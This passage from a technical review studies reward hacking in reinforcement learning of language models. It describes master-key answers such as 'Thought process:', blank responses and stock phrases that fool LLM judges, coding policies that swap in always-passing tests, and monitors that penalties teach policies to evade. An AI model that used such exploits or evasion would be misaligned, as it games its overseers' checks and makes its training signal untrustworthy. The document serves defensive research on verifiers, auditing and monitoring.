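WARM still only delayed the decline, though averaging ten models delayed it longer than averaging two. It also depends on shared pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a source of shared errors, so a developer can't get both its compute savings and the benefit of different pretraining. Other ensembles that save compute have the same limitation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some that attach several scoring layers to one shared model and others that give each member a small set of extra weights. It cites a study that found the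 extra weights more effective against reward hacking.

### Panels used as the training reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether a panel of language models could prevent a collapse during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without the reference answers. A judge read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

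When the policy judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy reached by training with true answers. When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. By then the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and repeated the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges, which were the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy learned wording that most of the judges accepted.

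This is stronger evidence of shared errors than it may seem, because averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to a judge that disagrees. If one of four judges lowers its probability of "Yes" from 99% to 1% while the others stay at 99%, the reward falls from −0.01 to about −1.2. One judge that firmly rejected the stock phrases should have kept training from favoring them. The result comes from one policy on one set of school problems, though, and the judges were small by 2026 standards.

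Giving a single judge the correct answers to a small share of the prompts helped more than adding three judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers for 10% of the prompts and declined only slightly with 1%.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses a panel as the training reward for answers graded against rubrics, and makes the spread of the judges' scores part of the reward. Like the variance penalty, this can discourage an exploit that divides the judges, but not one that they all accept. Judges can also share mistaken doubts. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), shared doubts train the policy to refuse, and using several judges doesn't remove the effect.

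### Nine judges, about two independent votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much errors overlap among nine judges from seven model families. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

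For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. If φ is the average correlation across all pairs, k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five are worth 1.96, and no number of judges with this correlation could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

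| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits better?) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

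Some of the shared errors might be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed on many of the same items. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, which doesn't use sentence pairs, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar correlations on RewardBench, averaging 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Frontier and weaker open models shared fewer errors, but mixed panels were not always more accurate, because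 weaker judges also make more mistakes.

Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right, even when researchers use it as the gold standard. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric study, each of the three frontier models agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of verdicts, but their unanimous rejections matched human experts' labels less closely, with a macro-F1 score of about 80 out of 100.

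Kohli's figures cover ordinary mistakes on fixed test items. Two judges could make unrelated errors on those items and still both accept a colon as a solution, so a low correlation between their errors wouldn't show that a panel is safe to train on.

### Adjusting for shared errors

If a developer knows how judges' errors overlap, a better rule than the majority vote might be possible. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate the quality of an answer from other features that influence many judges at once, such as its length. Their method needs no correct labels. For numerical scores, it takes the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, Θ, and splits it into two parts:

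Θ = S − L

S contains direct links between particular judges, and L contains the influence of a few hidden factors on all of them. CARE normally assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality, and weights the judges by how closely their scores track it. A second version, for yes-or-no decisions, assumes that each answer is either good or bad, with or without a misleading feature. It estimates how the judges score each of the four combinations, then calculates the probability that an answer is good.

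The researchers compared CARE with other ways of combining the same scores from 11 to 20 judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE's largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, where its average error was 0.623, 26.8% lower than the 0.851 for a majority vote. A simple mean of the scores achieved most of that reduction, with an average error of 0.686.

They also submitted six master keys as answers to the Multi-subject RLVR questions, with the reference answers included. The table gives false positive rates.

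| Response | Majority vote | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| A punctuation mark | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| "Solution" | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| "Step by step" | 57.1% | 39.2% |
| A blank response | 64.1% | 43.2% |
| Another punctuation mark | 57.7% | 49.6% |

The majority-vote column shows that real judges share a blind spot, as in the three-judge example. Even with at least 11 judges voting, the majority accepted an empty or meaningless response about half the time.

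CARE neutralized two of the keys completely, but a policy could switch to one of the other four. A blank response that the panel accepts 43% of the time would have an average advantage of about +0.6 on hard problems where the panel accepts 20% of all responses, by the formula from Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The test also contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many correct answers CARE would have accepted under the same conditions.

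Kohli's results on combining votes were less encouraging. One method estimated each judge's error rates without labels, and another weighted judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations directly, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

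The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest, because they measure improvement differently. Zhao, Shin and colleagues compare CARE with other rules for combining the same judges' outputs. Kohli measures how close a rule comes to what independent judges would achieve, which is a much harder standard to meet. On AlphaNLI, closing about 11% of the gap to that standard meant gaining 0.8 percentage points.

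The two studies also used different kinds of judges. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36% on MNLI, and each gave only a label. CARE's judges varied widely in size and gave graded scores, which leaves more room for a better weighting to help. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit but did not test CARE, so the studies don't show which of these differences matters most.

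Gupta and Joshi list the disagreement as unresolved and note that neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning. Training could undermine CARE's main assumption. If a policy learns to produce a feature that all the judges overrate, that feature could become the strongest influence on their scores, and CARE might then misidentify it as quality.

### What a panel costs

Nine judges of similar size cost about nine times as much to run as one. With nine judges, a training run the length of DeepSeek's, with more than five million answers, would need about 48 million verdicts. By Kohli's measure, going from five judges to nine adds only 0.22 of an independent vote, so a developer gets most of the benefit of a panel from five.

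In most of this evidence, one strong judge looks like a better choice than a panel. The best single judge in Kohli's panel matched or beat the majority vote on all four tests, within a margin of 0.2 points, using a ninth as many verdicts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a single stronger judge stopped the share of wrong credits from rising. But finding the best judge requires labelled answers, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to which exploits it would accept.

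Requiring unanimity can take much less compute than running every judge on every answer, because later judges only need to run on answers the earlier ones accepted. In the three-judge example, with a policy that is right 5% of the time, the first judge accepts 14% of answers and 5% pass both of the first two, so the panel averages 1.19 verdicts per answer instead of 3. The saving shrinks as the policy improves, and the average rises to 1.91 when half of its answers are correct. The panel still rejects 27% of correct answers.

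## Rule checks, hybrid verifiers and audits during training

Adding judges to a panel doesn't help if they all accept a lone colon as a correct answer. A program that compares final answers rejects the colon because it doesn't match the reference answer, such as 12. When these programs make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers.

### What rules get wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based checkers on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model. On the four mathematics datasets, an average of more than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. The table gives the share of correct answers each checker rejected.

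| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 14% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 53% |

Huang and colleagues' main figure, that 14% of correct answers are rejected, is for VERL, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers interpret the formulas and reject about half as many correct answers. Typical examples of wrongly rejected answers are 45° when the reference is π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference uses the symbol for choosing 4 items from n. Stronger models have more of their correct answers rejected because they solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

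A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but equivalent answers. The audit also found that one checker produced false positives by accepting any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small relative error.

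Tests for code tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong answers, because a wrong program can pass every test it is given. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. The errors did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because they contained nothing the policy could learn to repeat.

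### Sending only the rejected answers to a judge

A hybrid verifier runs the rule first. If the rule accepts an answer, the answer gets the reward. If the rule rejects it, a judge gives a second opinion. Suppose the rule accepts a share a of correct answers and f of wrong ones, and the judge accepts shares b and g of the correct and wrong answers that the rule rejected. The hybrid then accepts

- a + (1 − a)b of the correct answers
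- f + (1 − f)g of the wrong answers

The rule accepts the easy correct answers. Because f is close to zero for mathematics, the rule passes nearly every wrong answer to the judge, so the hybrid's false positive rate is almost equal to the judge's.

Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This raised the share of correct answers accepted across the four mathematics datasets from 93% to 96%. The judge's precision and the share of correct answers it accepted imply an average FPR of about 4.5%, ranging from under 2% on DeepScaleR to nearly 7% on Skywork-OR1. The table applies these averages to 1,000 answers, assuming the rule accepts no wrong ones.

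| Correct answers among the 1,000 | Correct answers rewarded by the rule | Correct answers rewarded by the hybrid | Wrong answers rewarded by the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 48 | 43 |
| 500 | 465 | 478 | 23 |
| 800 | 743 | 765 | 9 |

When a policy is usually wrong, the hybrid verifier rewards about two more correct answers and 43 wrong ones. This ratio is much better once the policy solves about half of its problems, as it did during most of Huang and colleagues' training.

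The hybrid raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 but took 25.7% more training time. Longer training with the rule alone did not close the gap. One likely reason is that a rule's rejections cluster on certain problems. If the rule can't recognize any correct answer to a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem however often it solves it. With General-Verifier as the second stage, the gain was 2.0 points on DeepScaleR, 1.9 on Skywork-OR1 and 3.6 on the science questions, where the rule had rejected about half of the correct answers.

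A hybrid verifier does not protect against an exploit that fools its judge. A policy that writes "{" fails the rule every time, so the judge alone decides whether it gets the reward. The run that collapsed into single symbols and gibberish used this design, with a fine-tuned judge checking the answers that Math-Verify rejected. Requiring both the rule and the judge to accept an answer would block the exploit, but the judge could then no longer recover correct answers that the rule rejects.

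### TinyV

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, use the same design with a small model trained to recover wrongly rejected answers. To measure how many there were, they had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. A checker called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 correctly formatted answers. The language models Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini both judged 38.5% of these to be correct, and a manual review of 200 such answers found only one mistake.

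The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14%, which is a share of the correct ones. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers. Early on, it found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. GRPO therefore got no signal from many problems that the policy had solved at least once. These rates may be unusually high, because Xu and colleagues had selected hard problems by pass rate, and a problem looks hard when a rule can't recognize its correct answers.

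Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points over the rule alone, about as much as Huang and colleagues' hybrid. Each training step took only 6% longer. Huang and colleagues' judge writes out its reasoning, which is probably part of why it slows training more, though the two projects also used different data and software. TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. It has the same risk as any hybrid, since every wrong answer the rule rejects goes to the model.

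### A run with a discriminative verifier

The xVerify models, which output a verdict without reasoning, accepted almost none of the responses in Huang and colleagues' static tests. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with xVerify-3B as the second stage of a hybrid verifier, and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the gold reward. The table gives four of the seven checkpoints they reported.

| Step | Training reward | Gold reward | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
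|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 15.2% |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 21.7% |

The two rewards were within 0.004 of each other at all seven checkpoints, whereas with the fine-tuned generative judge they had separated at around step 450. Accuracy on AIME 2024 ended slightly above 20.4%, the best result from the other hybrids on this dataset, but the test has only 30 problems.

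False positives raise the training reward and false negatives lower it, so the gap between the rewards can be small even if the verifier made many mistakes. In the static test on DeepScaleR, this hybrid rejected 2.3% of correct answers. If it rejected the same share at step 550, it must also have accepted about 3.5% of wrong answers to produce the reported gap of 0.003. The figures do rule out a takeover by an exploit that GPT-4o would recognize, such as the symbols and gibberish it recognized in the earlier run.

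This was one run with one policy and one dataset, and a run without hacking is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. The original DeepSeek judge also finished its run without a divergence, although it accepted 12.3% of the responses in the static tests. Lyu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They used the smaller xVerify-0.5B as the judge in six of their runs with seeded patterns, and no pattern spread in any of them. These results make discriminative verifiers a sensible choice for the model half of a hybrid verifier for mathematics. They don't show what would happen with essays or proofs, or with a stronger policy that can write patterns nobody has tested.

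A model-based verifier may also offer little benefit over a good rule. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Policies can learn to write answers in a form the rule recognizes, such as in a box, so some of the rule's false negatives disappear during training.

### Testing a verifier with planned mistakes

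Before training, a developer can look for errors by fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls (the structured requests by which a model uses other software). The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with tasks that have known answers.
2. Generate wrong responses of particular kinds, such as one that mentions the right number and then gives a different final answer.
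3. Run each response through a permissive version of the verifier and a strict one.
4. Examine every response that the permissive version accepts and the strict one rejects.

Each of these disagreements may be due to a missing check. Ray's flawed mathematics verifier accepted any response whose first number was right, and its false positive rate was 83%. Requiring a marked final answer lowered the rate to 23%, adding a check for contradictory final answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance then lowered it to zero. For code, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests. Ray planted these bugs and designed the responses to trigger them, so the rates show which repair fixes which bug but don't measure how common such bugs are.

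The same method found a weakness in a real checker, Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 mentioned the right value in a sentence without presenting it as the final answer. Whether these are errors depends on what the developer wants to reward. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off, since the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. But in this small test, both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses. The stricter one might reject some correct answers if they came in a wider range of formats.

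An FPR of zero can also be meaningless. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls in the test, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An audit therefore has to count unreadable responses separately from those the verifier read and rejected.

Ray tested these verifiers with a simple learning algorithm that chose among fixed response templates, not by training a language model. The algorithm's average reward reached 0.97 with the flawed mathematics verifier, but the strict version accepted only 17% of its choices. Without templates, a language model has to discover responses that exploit the flaw, which may take much longer or never happen.

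### Measuring errors on the policy's own answers

Planned mistakes may not include the ones a policy actually makes, so the developer should also measure the verifier's FPR on answers sampled from the starting policy, with the same set-up as in training.

To find the wrong answers, an audit needs a trusted label for every answer. If the judge will grade mathematics, an easy way to get these labels is to audit it on problems with whole-number answers, which a rule can check reliably. Lyu and colleagues did this, and their rule agreed with a manual check on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the answer was correct but outside the required box.

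If the verifier rejects all n wrong answers in a test, its true false positive rate on such answers is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 1% for n = 300. But a verifier with an average rate of 1% can still accept every wrong answer of a particular kind, if that kind makes up 1% of the wrong answers. The developer therefore needs to read the accepted wrong answers, group them by what they have in common, and test each group separately.

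The next step is to estimate each suspicious pattern's exposure, which also requires knowing its share of the policy's responses. Lyu and colleagues estimated these shares from 4,000 responses, 16 to each of 250 problems, which is about 5% as many as one of their training runs generated. A pattern that the judge always accepts would have to make up 0.75% of responses to reach the lowest exposure at which a pattern spread in their main runs. It would then appear about 30 times in the sample.

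In their follow-up runs, the researchers also used exposure to predict when exploitation would start. Exploitation started within the predicted range of steps for all nine patterns they had correctly named as the first to spread.

A sample of that size is too small for bigger or longer runs. A pattern that makes up 1 in 10,000 responses has a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 4,000, but it would appear in more than half of training iterations of the size Huang and colleagues used. Exposure also predicts only which pattern spreads first. A low score for every known pattern is a reason to start training, but the run still needs monitoring.

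For code, false positives often come from particular test suites. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 sampled programs per task to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

### Watching the run

Tracking a gold reward during training need not add much work. With batches as large as Huang and colleagues', if a developer used the gold judge to score 1,000 answers every 50 iterations, that would be about one answer for every 400 the policy generates in training.

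Both verifiers should judge the same answers. With 1,000 answers and an average reward near 0.5, each average has a standard error of about 0.016, so comparing separate samples could easily hide a gap of 0.02. If the verifiers judge the same 1,000 answers and disagree on 1%, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.003. Counting disagreements in each direction separately also prevents false positives and false negatives from cancelling out. The gold judge should preferably come from a different model family.

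Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a verifier that is accurate on early answers may not be on later ones. They also recommend reporting the final checkpoint along with the best one, because reporting only the best can hide a late collapse.

When the training verifier's reward and the gold judge's reward diverge, the quickest way to find the cause is to read responses that the verifier accepted and the judge rejected. A sudden drop in response length is another reason to stop and read. A plot of length would have shown the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' run. If an exploit accounts for 10% of accepted responses, reading 20 of them at random gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

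Response length does not reveal many other exploits. Policies trained on rubrics or process reward models have written long, elaborate answers that were wrong or unhelpful, so it is worth reading some outputs even when every training curve looks normal. Language models can help with this reading, but they miss a lot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of cheating by coding agents in which a detector's macro-F1 score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the detector compared ten records of the agents' work. It still did poorly on cheating that depended on what the code meant.

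### Using the gold reward for some of the training

A developer who has a gold verifier could also use it for occasional training steps. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an error-free one at regular intervals. For errors that normally made training plateau, doing this on one step in ten mostly removed the plateau, although the policy still learned more slowly than with the error-free checker at every step.

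The policy usually kept producing the pattern that triggered the error, even as its responses came to include correct reasoning, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker accepts them all, and training works like an ordinary run with a good verifier in which nine out of ten steps have no effect.

With an error that normally caused collapse, using the gold verifier on one training step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the gold verifier on one step in two. A likely reason is that the policy stops producing correct answers between gold steps, so the gold verifier has nothing to reinforce.

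In a run as long as DeepSeek's, using the gold verifier on one step in ten would require over 500,000 verdicts, and using it on one in two would require about 2.7 million. A stronger language model could provide that many, but people couldn't. Egashira and colleagues' gold verifier also made no mistakes. If the gold verifier is an LLM judge, the policy could learn its errors too, and the developer would need another measure to detect them.

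### GRAFT: learning hacks in parameters that can be deleted

Penalizing responses that a monitor flags as hacks can teach a policy to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new parameters, the retain and forget adapters, to every layer. Both are active while the policy writes its training responses. If the monitor flags a response as reward hacking, training updates only the forget adapter and doubles the size of the update. Otherwise, training updates both adapters. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter, which ideally removes the hacking too. The policy gets no extra reward for evading the monitor, so it has no incentive to learn evasion.

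The method also leaves flagged responses out of the group average:

A = (r − mean reward of the unflagged responses) / standard deviation of all rewards

Suppose a group of eight answers contains four flagged hacks and one honest correct answer, each with a reward of 1, and three wrong answers with a reward of 0. Ordinary GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.77. Under GRAFT, the flagged hacks no longer raise the mean reward, so it falls from 0.625 to 0.25 and the correct answer's advantage rises to 1.55.

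The retain adapter must eventually work without the forget adapter, so GRAFT also trains it alone on a separate task, which should be one where hacking is impossible.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the test for checking it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first of these. The researchers had fine-tuned the model beforehand so that it cheated in 4.7% of responses at the start.

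With both adapters active, the policy cheated in the way the monitor detects in up to 38% of responses. Deleting the forget adapter reduced all cheating to almost zero. On a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, averaged over eight runs. When both adapters instead learned from every response, as a comparison, the model solved just as many puzzles but still cheated 22% of the time after one adapter was deleted. Removing the cheating therefore depended on sending the flagged responses to only one adapter.

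Undetected cheating never became common, even before the deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest that the policy was already earning full reward from the detected kind, so it had little to gain by switching. This explanation doesn't cover their six toy tasks. In some of those, a much smaller model kept using undetected hacks throughout training. GRAFT still reduced hacking more than the other methods tested there, but it often did worse at the task. Without the separate training of the retain adapter, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks and below the starting model's in another.

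A larger experiment applied GRAFT to supervised training. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained hacking, and labelled only a fifth of the hacking records. When prompted to look for ways around the task, the model trained with GRAFT did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely hacked, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers ran each method only once.

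GRAFT fails if almost every response is a hack, because the retain adapter then has almost no legitimate responses to learn from. The forget adapter can also learn useful skills, which are lost when it is deleted. Undetected hacks may remain after the deletion if they have little in common with the detected ones.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules with simple gaps. They did not test an LLM as the monitor. A rule could easily flag a lone "{" or "Thought process:", so GRAFT might work against such exploits. But a wrong proof that fools the judge would probably also fool a similar monitor, and both adapters would then learn from it as they would from a correct proof.
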